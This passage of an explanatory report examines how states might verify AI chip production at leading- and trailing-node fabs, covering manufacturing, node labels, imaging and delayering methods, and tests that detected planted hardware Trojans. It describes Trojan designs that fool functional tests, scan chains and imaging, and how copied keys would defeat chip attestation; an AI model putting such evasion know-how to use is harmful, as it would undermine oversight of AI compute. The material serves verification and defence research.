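# Verifying the production of AI chips at leading-node and trailing-node fabrication plants

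## How AI chips are made and what an inspector may need to check

Verifying AI chip production means checking, on behalf of one state, which AI chips another state makes, how many, and whether they match a design both states have agreed on. An AI chip is an integrated circuit specialised for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors and Google's Tensor Processing Units. Leading AI models need at least tens of thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them. Most proposals for international limits on AI therefore start with chips, which an inspector can find and count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. As of December 2026, no agreement of this kind is known to be in force.

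In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. A state would often be both at once, as Prover for its own factories and Verifier for its rival's. A Verifier can use satellite photography and espionage without the Prover's help, but it needs that help to enter a factory or read a chip's design files. What the Verifier can check therefore depends heavily on how much help the Prover will give.

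### From a design to a working chip

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and its successors are designed and made in much the same way. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory. Its engineers set the requirements, divide the circuit into blocks, design some blocks and license others ready-made, and write an abstract description of the logic. Software turns that description into a netlist (the list of components and the connections between them) and then into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer. The layout suits only one manufacturing process, because the engineers work from a kit of rules and data that the manufacturer supplies for that process. For a top AI chip, all this takes a year or longer, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023).

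The layout then goes to a semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab. The H100's fab belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC or a specialist supplier first makes the masks, patterned plates that are each used to print one layer of the circuit. Engineers distort the shapes on a mask to cancel out the way light bends at such small scales, so an inspector who compared a mask with the layout by eye would see differences even if the mask had been made faithfully from that layout.

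Printing starts on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines deposit a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical, expose the coating to ultraviolet light in the pattern of the mask, wash part of the coating away, and etch the film where the coating is gone. Then they strip off the remaining coating and repeat the process with another pattern. The early rounds build the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and the later rounds build the metal wiring above them. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives a total of about 5,000 steps for a modern fab, with wafers travelling in batches of 25. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies, and a mask prints its layer on all of them, so an altered mask changes every die in the same way.

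Electrical probes test the dies, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. The share of dies that work is the yield, which is often low when a process is new. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported yields of 10–20% for Samsung and 60–80% for TSMC when they began 3-nanometre production in 2022.

Good dies go on to packaging. For the H100, TSMC mounts the main processor on a thin slice of silicon wiring, beside five or six stacks of memory dies known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists three HBM suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Outside contractors do much of the industry's simpler packaging. The packaged chip then goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

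At some point during these final steps, the designer or its test contractor typically writes a secret number, unique to each chip, into the hardware. Harack and colleagues note that the H100 has a private key of this kind. The key and the fixed circuitry around it form the chip's root of trust, which is the basis for trusting what the chip reports about itself. When a remote Verifier asks which software a chip is running, the chip signs its response with the key, which ties the response to that piece of hardware. Anyone who copied the key during installation could forge the same signature on a different machine, and inspecting the chip's circuitry would not reveal that the key had been copied.

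### What a node name means

Manufacturers label their processes with a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The label once gave the size of the features on the chip, but it no longer corresponds to any physical dimension. Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading it as a generation, like 4G and 5G in mobile networks. TSMC's N3, Samsung's 3GAE and Intel 3 all belong roughly to the 3 nm generation, in which the thin silicon fins that form the transistors are about 5 nm wide. Processes with different numbers in their names can also be classed together. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* puts TSMC's N5, 4N and 4NP in a single group.

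A ban on chips "below 7 nm" would depend on a label that the manufacturer chooses. Transistor density is a more reliable measure (an estimated 216 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N3E process), although it varies with the kind of circuit. A rule could also refer to the shape of the transistor. Transistors were planar, lying flat on the silicon, until Intel introduced fins at 22 nm and other companies followed at 16 or 14 nm. At 3 nm for Samsung, and 2 nm for TSMC and Intel, the controlling gate wraps all the way round the channel. Some export controls, including those on design software, already refer to non-planar transistors instead of relying on node names alone.

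### Leading-node and trailing-node fabs

A leading-node fab runs the newest and densest processes, and a trailing-node fab runs older ones with larger features. There is no agreed cutoff between the two. FAS's *Taking on the World's Factory* calls chips below 16 nm cutting-edge and chips of 28 nm or above trailing-edge, which leaves a gap, while the industry association SEMI counts 7 nm and below as advanced. Stating the node each time is therefore safer than relying on the labels.

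The clearest difference in equipment between leading-node and trailing-node fabs is EUV lithography, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC uses it for its 5 nm and 3 nm processes. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Trailing-node fabs print with longer wavelengths and can buy their equipment from more suppliers.

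There are also far more trailing-node fabs than leading-node fabs. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 fabs and production lines worldwide, including 150 that have not yet begun volume production, and ranks China first in installed capacity. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including memory and sensors. SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025) reports a SEMI forecast that capacity at 7 nm and below would pass one million wafers a month in 2026 and reach 1.4 million in 2028, about an eighth of all 300 mm capacity.

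A handful of companies hold that eighth. An industry list, *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), shows TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC making logic chips below 14 nm, with Japan's Rapidus aiming to start 2 nm production in 2027. TSMC is much the largest. Its 2 nm production is ramping up at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and Tom's Hardware estimates a capacity of about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. In Arizona TSMC already makes 4 nm chips, and Focus Taiwan reports that a second fab there will begin 3 nm production in the second half of 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 7 nm and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue, with 3 nm alone at 33% and 2 nm at 8%, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報*, a Taiwanese news report on the company's results. (Newer wafers cost more, so their share of the wafers themselves is smaller.)

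Trailing-node production is much more scattered. TSMC makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips at Kumamoto in Japan and is building a plant in Dresden for 28 nm down to 12 nm. *Fab Tracker April 2026* also lists UMC, GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and many Chinese firms, across more than half a dozen countries.

Leading-node fabs are harder to inspect because they make many kinds of chips and can change nodes. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment. TSMC is also converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is fairly cheap because the newer process uses 85–90% of the same tools.

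### Three claims that need different evidence

"We are complying" can mean several things, and proof of one may be worthless for another.

A Prover may claim that it made a certain number of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a production cap among the rules that fab inspections could check. The number of chips made limits how much computing power a state can add. Knowing that number also helps with later verification. Harack and colleagues argue that when the total supply of chips is finite and known, each chip the Verifier can account for leaves fewer for forbidden uses. The evidence consists of wafers, yields, test records and packages. Suppose 60 large dies fit on a wafer and a fab processes 1,000 wafers. At 80% yield it has 48,000 working chips, and at 60% it has 36,000. A Prover that achieved 80% but reported 60% could set aside 12,000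 chips while still reporting every wafer.

An inspector may also need to check that the chips match an agreed design, which even a perfect count cannot show. The chips could contain a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuit. It might leak the secret key, switch off a limit when a certain signal arrives, or make the chip under-report its own work. The designer, a mask maker or the fab could insert one. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* separates this problem from the more familiar one of protecting a finished chip against outside attackers, and notes that researchers have explored it less.

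The design claim matters so much because many schemes for policing AI would rely on chips to report how they are used, and those reports are only as trustworthy as the chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), when the same chip both runs the AI workload and verifies it, tighter security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip or changing its supply chain. Unless there is a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of chips, the paper expects today's hardware to have flaws that nobody can repair. One response is to move the checking onto a separate, simpler chip, such as the proposed guarantee processor, which a trailing-node fab could make. The Verifier then has to trust that chip instead. Even a chip that matches the agreed design may be insecure, because the design may contain a weakness that one side overlooked.

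Last, a Prover may claim that nobody under its control made AI chips anywhere else. This is harder to verify because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a state can open a declared factory to visitors but cannot show them that no undeclared one exists. Secret production would make even a careful accounting of known chips misleading. The evidence has to come from outside the declared fabs, for instance from sales of lithography machines or from satellite images. Money and engineers committed to declared fabs are not available for secret ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab cannot produce frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity it would need. They expect this barrier to last for some years, but to weaken if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

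Koopmanschap and Barten also give what is probably the best reason to verify production. If every new chip enters monitoring as it leaves the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise they have to keep searching, and the search gets harder as the hidden facilities get smaller.

### What exists in late 2026

Export controls are the main instrument in force. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and Japan and the Netherlands added equipment controls in 2023. These national rules give no state a right to inspect another's fabs. They also depend on being able to check who ends up with a chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the controls do not themselves provide that ability. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*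 cites an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. If the allegation is true, TSMC made chips in bulk for a customer it had misidentified, even though it had strong commercial reasons to keep good records.

Companies also audit their suppliers, and some governments accredit theirs. According to Rambus, a chip-technology company, the US defence department's "Trusted" scheme covers design, fabrication, packaging and test. These arrangements provide experience in checking a production chain, but the buyer and supplier both want the checks to succeed, and a supplier that refuses access can lose the contract. A rival state has neither of these reasons to be open with inspectors.

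Everything beyond this is a proposal. The most explicit is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, monitoring would start at fabrication, and production would halt at any plant where tracking was not feasible. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip production facility and the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues surveyed known countermeasures against tampering, from design through manufacturing, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend layered checks, with the strictest reserved for chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

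## Checking a finished chip without destroying it

An inspector would ideally confirm that a finished AI chip's circuits match the agreed design and leave the chip usable. Harack and colleagues argued in July 2025 that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot do this for a chip from a leading-node fab. They know of no non-destructive way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. They write that simpler chips made at much larger nodes avoid this problem, but they leave the practical limits to future research. Those limits depend on the inspection method, which could be anything from running test programs, which costs almost nothing, to imaging the chip at a synchrotron, a building-sized X-ray source.

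### Functional and electrical tests

The cheapest check is to run the chip on test inputs and compare its outputs with those the design should produce. This catches a wrong product, a missing feature or an ordinary defect. It is a poor way to find a hardware Trojan, because the inspector can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a Trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, trying every such number at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

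For deeper tests, manufacturers use scan chains, which the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. A scan chain is extra wiring that links the chip's registers, the small memory cells that hold values between steps of a calculation. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the chain, lets the logic between the registers act on it, and shifts the result out. The number of possible patterns doubles with each added register, so nobody tries them all, but scan chains are good at finding accidental faults in a known circuit.

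Scan tests are bad at finding deliberate flaws. The chip runs in a special mode during the test, and a Trojan can detect that mode and give correct answers until the test ends. Designers also keep the test patterns secret and often permanently disable the scan chain before sale, because an attacker could use it to read out the chip's contents. A Verifier would therefore need the Prover to supply the patterns and leave the chain enabled, perhaps with a fuse to disable it after inspection.

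Conference slides by bunnie (*IRIS*, December 2024) describe a hypothetical Trojan that needs only between ten and a few hundred logic cells, each a handful of transistors. A processor normally checks whether a program may read a part of memory. The altered processor skips this check when a load instruction uses a register that compiled programs hardly ever use for that purpose. It might do so only after a harmless-looking dummy instruction has armed the Trojan. Random testing would be very unlikely to produce the right sequence.

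### Comparing power use and emissions

A transistor draws a small pulse of current when it switches, and the current produces heat and electromagnetic emissions. Extra circuitry therefore changes a chip's power draw and can also delay the chip's signals. An inspector runs the same program on the suspect chip and a trusted reference chip, measures both chips with equipment that fits on a laboratory bench, and looks for differences that noise cannot explain.

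A Trojan is hard to detect because it is a tiny part of the chip. One with 100 cells of ten transistors each makes up only one part in 50 million of a chip with 50 billion transistors. Normal manufacturing variation makes two Trojan-free chips differ by far more than that. The inspector can improve the odds of detection by exercising one small block at a time, which raises the Trojan's share of the activity, but a Trojan that has not been triggered may barely switch.

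Some alterations add no circuitry. The cipher AES-256 scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a chip can save space by using one circuit repeatedly for all of them. In bunnie's example, a saboteur ties together a few control inputs so that only two rounds affect the result, although the circuit still runs through all 14. The timing and power use look the same or nearly the same. Decryption still recovers the original data because it has the same flaw as encryption. If the key never leaves the chip, an inspector could discover the change only by mathematically analyzing the encrypted output. The edit might only require moving some vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers.

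### Infrared imaging through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses this to look into chips that are already soldered to a circuit board. An infrared lamp shines through the back of the die, the light reflects off the metal layer nearest the transistors, and a digital camera records it. The camera needs only to have its infrared filter removed. At 1,000 nm the signal is about a hundred times weaker than in visible light, so the method compensates with a stronger lamp and exposures of a few seconds.

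For this method, bunnie puts the cost of a manual setup at under €300 and an automated one at about €5,000. The automated machine images a square millimetre in seconds, so a large AI processor of 800 mm² might take about an hour, plus time to stitch the images together.

This kind of inspection cannot resolve small features. An ordinary microscope is limited to about half a wavelength, or roughly 0.5 µm here (*Silicon hemisphere nails resolution*, Laser Focus World, 2001). The pixels in Huang's sharpest published image in the 2023 paper are 1.13 µm across, which is more than the 0.8 µm height of a typical logic gate at 28 nm.

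Infrared inspection is less useful at smaller nodes. At 130 nm, bunnie can match individual gates to the design file and has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on the chip. At 22 nm, a gate may be only a few pixels, but the image still limits the number of hidden gates to the equivalent of a couple of dozen flip-flops (one-bit memory circuits). At the most advanced nodes, hundreds of gates could escape notice, although the size of a memory block can still be measured to within a few rows or columns. That is enough to expose a substituted chip or a large added block, but not to find the memory-protection Trojan. The method fails on chips with backside power delivery, which some of the newest processes use, because metal covers the surface the light has to pass through.

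Infrared images are more useful when combined with a scan test. A Trojan needs extra gates to fake the right answers, and the image limits how many could be hidden. The designer can increase the number of gates a fake needs by having the test combine values from normal operation into a checksum. Huang estimates that at 28 nm, a few bits of such stored state would force the Trojan to occupy several square micrometres, enough to change how the area reflects light. This is still more a plan than a tested procedure. In December 2024 the software for counting gates automatically was still in development, and Huang describes the combined result as probabilistic.

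The infrared camera would not detect the alteration to AES-256, which changes only wiring in the middle layers. It would also miss a Trojan that uses the spare gates commercial chips carry for late bug fixes, since this adds no gates to count, unless the designer has connected the spares to the scan chain. The camera also needs a chip with a bare, preferably polished back and lightly doped silicon. bunnie notes that the heavily doped silicon in Intel's chips, and possibly in those of China's SMIC, scatters too much light. An agreement that relied on this method would have to specify the wafer and the packaging as well as the circuit.

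### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, and their wavelengths are well under a nanometre, so the lenses limit the resolution, not the wavelength. Commercial X-ray scanners for chips typically resolve 300 nm to 1 µm, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). This is hardly better than infrared, although X-rays do show the chip in three dimensions.

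Ptychography avoids the problem by not using an image-forming lens. *New X-ray world record*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, describes how the laboratory does this. The sample moves in tiny steps through a narrow X-ray beam, and at each step a detector records the pattern of scattered rays. Neighbouring spots overlap, so each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, and an algorithm finds the structure that would have produced them all. Turning the sample and repeating the scan gives a three-dimensional image. The beam must be very bright and its waves must be in step, which in practice requires a synchrotron.

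The institute first imaged a 22 nm Intel processor bought from a local shop for about $50. The X-rays could penetrate only about 30 µm, so the team cut out a cylinder 10 µm wide (Levi and Aeppli, 2022, *The Naked Chip*). The images, published in 2017, had a resolution of about 15 nm. Cutting out the sample ruins the chip, so an inspector could not use this method on a chip that must stay intact.

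A later version, laminography, leaves the chip whole. The operator tilts it so that the beam passes through the thin direction, and then rotates it in its own plane. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* reports a test on a full 16 nm chip, in which a small region came out at 18.9 nm resolution with all the wiring layers visible. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, then checked whether such an image could expose a discrepancy. They inserted false wiring into a small part of the design file, and their software found the mismatch with the X-ray data. (The chip itself was genuine, so this tested the comparison and not the discovery of a real Trojan.)

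Since then, resolution has improved faster than the area covered. In 2024 the institute reached 4 nm on a 7 nm commercial chip by taking many short exposures and correcting for a slight wobble in the beam. But the sample was less than 5 µm wide, and the team had cut it from the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

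Laboratory machines can image chips without a synchrotron. At the US standards institute NIST, Fonseca and colleagues imaged about 1,200 µm³ of a 130 nm chip at 75–80 nm resolution in just over 10 hours, and found that less than two hours of data would have given nearly as good a result. In their method, an electron beam strikes a platinum film on the back of the chip and produces X-rays right beside the circuit. Levine, Alpert and colleagues had already shown in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023) that the region being imaged need not be cut out of the larger circuit. However, the NIST team had to thin the sample to a total of about 12 µm, and an earlier paper from the project, *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), acknowledges that the chip stops working during preparation. That paper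 calls the method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated, whereas a treaty negotiator would use the word for a method that leaves the chip working.

### From a speck to a whole processor

At the speed Holler and colleagues achieved, scanning an entire AI processor die of 800 mm² would take about 4,400 years. They took 60 hours to scan a circle 40 µm across, an area of about 1,260 µm². The die, which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has roughly 640,000 times that area. Even with no overlap between scans, covering it would take 38 million hours.

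The other published rates scale up as follows.

| Source | Node | Resolution | Area imaged | Time | Condition of the sample | 800 mm² at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler and colleagues, overview scan | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | Full chip | 30 years |
| Holler and colleagues, detailed scan | 16 nm | 19 nm | 40 µm across | 60 hours | Full chip | 4,400 years |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2024 record | 7 nm | 4 nm | Under 5 µm across | 40 hours | Cut out of the chip | Over 180,000 years |
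| Fonseca and colleagues | 130 nm | 75–80 nm | About 25 × 10 µm | 10 hours | Thinned, no longer working | 3,700 years |

*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports scanning a cube 20 µm on a side, or 8,000 cubic micrometres, in under three hours. That rate would cut the time needed to scan the processor to about 700 years. The rate that bunnie quotes for ptychography, 20 cubic micrometres in about three hours, is 400 times slower. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports time savings of up to 9.57-fold from machine learning.

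A much larger gain would have to come from brighter beams. Holler and colleagues expected that better synchrotrons and optics could together raise the useful X-ray flux by a factor of 10,000. Dividing 4,400 years by that factor gives 160 days. They forecast more cautiously that one square millimetre would take just under 30 hours at 50 nm resolution, or 2.7 years for the whole processor. If they used the gain to sharpen the image instead, they could reach 2 nm at the old speed, but scanning the processor would again take 4,400 years. An inspector would need close to 2 nm resolution to see the 5 nm fins of a 3 nm chip.

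Levi and Aeppli optimistically predict that no flaw or "fiendish trick" will escape detection, and that a few days' work could in principle yield meaningful information about the integrity of even the most advanced chip. But they concede that a complete scan at the highest resolution would be impractical, and suggest zooming in on areas of interest. That works for an engineer chasing a known fault, but an inspector looking for a Trojan doesn't know where to zoom in, and a saboteur who knows which areas inspectors favour can use another. With the hoped-for flux, a coarse scan at 250 nm could cover a square centimetre in under 30 hours, and so the 800 mm² processor in about ten days, but it would show only the larger wiring and miss the ten-cell Trojan.

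Newer results have not changed this. The Swiss synchrotron has been undergoing an upgrade that could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour, but the same team wrote in September 2025 that X-ray methods were still too slow for large-scale chip inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, 2025). RAVEN, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, sought faster tools for imaging whole chips, but no known public result shows that it imaged an entire leading-node processor intact.

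Harack and colleagues are therefore right in practice, though their wording is a little too strong. A technique for imaging a region of an unbroken chip exists, but it is many thousands of times too slow. That kind of gap can close, so the drafters of a treaty meant to last for decades should not assume it is permanent. Thickness is another problem. Huang's calculations assume a die 300 µm thick, ten times the penetration depth that Levi and Aeppli give, so an inspector would probably have to grind away most of the silicon before an X-ray scan. It is doubtful that an 800 mm² processor would still work after the grinding and the radiation.

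A transistor's behaviour depends on doping, the trace impurities in its silicon. A saboteur can disable a transistor by changing only its doping, and even a perfect X-ray image may not show the change. Huang writes that such changes would be invisible to infrared, electron microscopes and ptychography. Holler and colleagues suggest that the same X-ray microscope could detect the impurities by their fluorescence, which would add another scan.

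### Why a reference chip does not solve the problem

Several of these methods compare the suspect chip with a trusted one, called a golden chip. A Verifier has no obvious way to get one.

The Prover could supply the reference chip, but if the Prover altered a mask, the reference chip and the suspect chip would contain the same Trojan and match. bunnie states that the method looks for a modified chip and assumes the supply chain also contains unmodified ones. It therefore suits a buyer worried about tampering by a courier or distributor, but not a Verifier whose suspect controls the whole production run.

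The Verifier could instead pick a chip at random and establish what is in it. For a leading-node chip, the only thorough way to do this is delayering, which destroys the chip. This leaves the Verifier with photographs and a second chip that is presumably the same, but Harack and colleagues point out that there is no test to confirm that it is. Software can be checked with a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit of a file, but nothing similar exists for physical objects. Two untampered chips of the same design always differ slightly, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, and a small Trojan can fall within that tolerance.

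How much doubt the Verifier can accept about each chip depends on what one bad chip can do. If a cheat needs to alter thousands of chips to gain anything, some doubt about each is acceptable. But Harack and colleagues describe a case in which a single altered chip, installed in a secure cluster, gives an outsider access to the unencrypted data of the whole group. Testing other chips, however many, would not rule that out.

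A check shows a chip's condition only at the time of the check. Many people handle a chip on its way to a synchrotron and back, and one of them could tamper with it or swap it after the check, which Huang calls an "evil courier" attack. The inspector would have to guard the chip until it is installed, or use a method like infrared imaging that works after installation.

If the inspection method can read the actual circuit, the Verifier can compare the chip with the agreed layout instead of a golden chip. Huang compared infrared images of a 130 nm chip directly with its design file, and Holler and colleagues did the same with X-ray images of a small region at 16 nm. This comparison requires the Prover to give the Verifier the design, or at least let both sides examine it together. A company such as Nvidia would be reluctant to do this for its best processor but might accept it for a small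 security chip.

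## Taking apart a sample of finished chips

A Verifier who cannot look inside a leading-node chip without breaking it can still take apart a small sample and use the results to judge the rest. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a finished batch, strip off their layers (delayering), photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the photographs with the agreed layout. The chip industry already uses this method to trace failures and settle lawsuits over copied circuits. How much the Verifier learns about the unopened chips depends on how likely the sample is to include an altered chip and whether the laboratory would recognise the altered circuit.

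### Removing and photographing the layers

The laboratory must first remove the die from its package. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware, reports that laboratories mostly use acid on plastic packages and a milling machine on packages that hold several dies under a metal lid. Technicians then often sacrifice one die by cutting straight down through it. The cut edge shows the material and thickness of every layer, which they need to know before choosing how to remove the layers. It also shows the dimensions of the transistors and the type of manufacturing process, according to *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026). A Verifier could therefore use the same cut to check whether the Prover used the node it declared.

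Technicians remove each layer by etching it with chemicals, polishing it away or bombarding it with ions. They have to keep the surface flat, because a photograph of a sloping surface shows parts of two layers at once. If they remove too much, they damage the next layer before photographing it and need another chip to get that image.

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a fine beam of electrons across the exposed layer and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. Each picture covers only a small area, so the operator takes up to 1,000 overlapping pictures, and software stitches them into a mosaic by matching the overlaps. The software then stacks the mosaics of neighbouring layers, warping them slightly so that the vias in one layer meet the wires in the next.

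Next, software marks which parts of each picture are wire, via or transistor. This step is still unreliable. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) attributes this to noise, uneven image quality and the complexity of the structures, and a program trained on one chip often does badly on another. Once the parts are marked, the software traces the wires and vias between logic gates and writes out the netlist.

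Mistakes carry through to the netlist. A speck of dust may hide a via, and a smear between two wires may appear as a short circuit that the chip does not have. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, and that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand.

A Verifier who holds the agreed layout has an easier job than someone copying an unknown chip, because the laboratory only has to look for departures from a known drawing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work into checking that the manufactured chip matches the layout and checking that the layout matches the netlist. The first check needs a microscope, but the second involves only files, so dust and bad photographs cannot affect it. For the second check, the Verifier could extract the circuit from the layout file, or re-run the design software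 and see whether it produces the same layout. Re-running the software is less attractive because it can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design and may give a different layout each time.

### A test with planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest public test of the first check. It used four chips that Moos had designed as a doctoral student and ordered from manufacturers at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the layout files instead, which is equivalent for the purpose of the comparison. The rest of the team then looked for places where chip and layout disagreed, without knowing what had changed or where.

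The changes were to standard cells, the small ready-made groups of transistors that designers use to build a circuit. A working cell performs one simple operation, such as NAND, while filler cells with no function occupy the gaps. Each altered layout had ten changes, according to the team's public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. In four places, the layout showed a filler cell where the chip had a working one, as if a saboteur had added circuitry in an empty spot. In the other six, it showed a different working cell of the same size, as if a saboteur had swapped one for another. In total, the four layouts had 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

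The cells lie at the bottom of the stack of layers, so the team milled the chip from behind, dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells. Pictures taken from behind are mirror images, and small errors in stitching them together had bent the mosaic into a slight trapezoid. After correcting for both to line up the mosaic with the layout, the software cut out a picture of every cell. Where the layout showed filler, it checked for vias, which filler cells lack. Where the layout showed a working cell, it compared the picture with that of another cell on the same chip with the same label.

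The method therefore doesn't need a golden chip. It also needs little of the layout, since the published files give only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells searched | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area searched | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
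| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check each one. All three misses were swapped cells at 28 nm. Dust and debris spoiled the pictures of 161 cells, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that a single hair can cover a whole row of cells at 28 nm. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips, so a well-funded inspectorate could probably do better.

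In other ways the test was easier than a real inspection. The team photographed only the layer that contains the cells, so they would have missed a change to the wiring above it, such as the few moved vias that weaken AES-256. Moos also put the changes in random positions, whereas a saboteur would look for two cells that are hard to tell apart.

The chips were also small. At the 28 nm rate, a single microscope would take about 3.4 years to photograph one layer of an 800 mm² AI processor. If false alarms grew in proportion to area, there would be about 300,000, which would take 5,000 hours to check at a minute each. One layer of a 10 mm² security chip would take 16 days to photograph and about 60 hours to check. The method is therefore already practical for a small trailing-node chip, but a leading-node processor would require an industrial-scale effort.

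### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same photographs to find out whether the three misses were due to bad pictures or to cells that really do look the same. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into one clean pattern. Their program flagged a cell if it fitted another type's pattern better than the pattern for its labeled type.

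This method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms fell to 30 at 90 nm and 91 at 28 nm, and rose slightly to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm there were more than 5,000, because the program mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. The original method had raised only six at 65 nm. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

They also found that some cell types with different functions have identical via patterns, so no analysis of via positions can tell them apart. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and none at 65 nm, although some pairs at 65 nm came close. In most of these pairs, the two cells have opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it, so a saboteur who swapped them could reverse the result of a logic operation without moving a wire.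 Sharper pictures of the same layer would not reveal the swap. Photographing the lowest metal layer as well would separate some similar pairs, but probably not the one at 90 nm.

On average, cells at 28 nm looked more alike than cells at the three older nodes did, and the researchers expect cells at smaller nodes to look even more alike. They base this forecast on four cell libraries, one per node, so another manufacturer's 28 nm cells might be easier or harder to tell apart.

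Designers can avoid this problem in new chips with little effect on size or performance. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from a 28 nm processor design, its area grew by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its signal delays by 0.047%. A saboteur could still insert a barred cell, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. An agreement could make this a design rule for a new security chip, but the rule would not help with AI processors already in production.

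Changes to doping are harder to detect. Huang states that electron microscopes cannot show them, which is true of ordinary images, but special techniques can make doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues expect that using these techniques evenly across a whole die would be expensive and difficult.

### Below 28 nm

Laboratories can take apart newer chips than the ones in these tests. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for 10 nm chips that also starts from the back. The researchers grind the silicon down to less than 5 µm and take a first set of pictures, in which differently doped regions, called wells, appear lighter or darker. The wells show where each type of transistor belongs. Xenon difluoride gas then eats away the rest of the silicon and stops at the insulation between the transistors.

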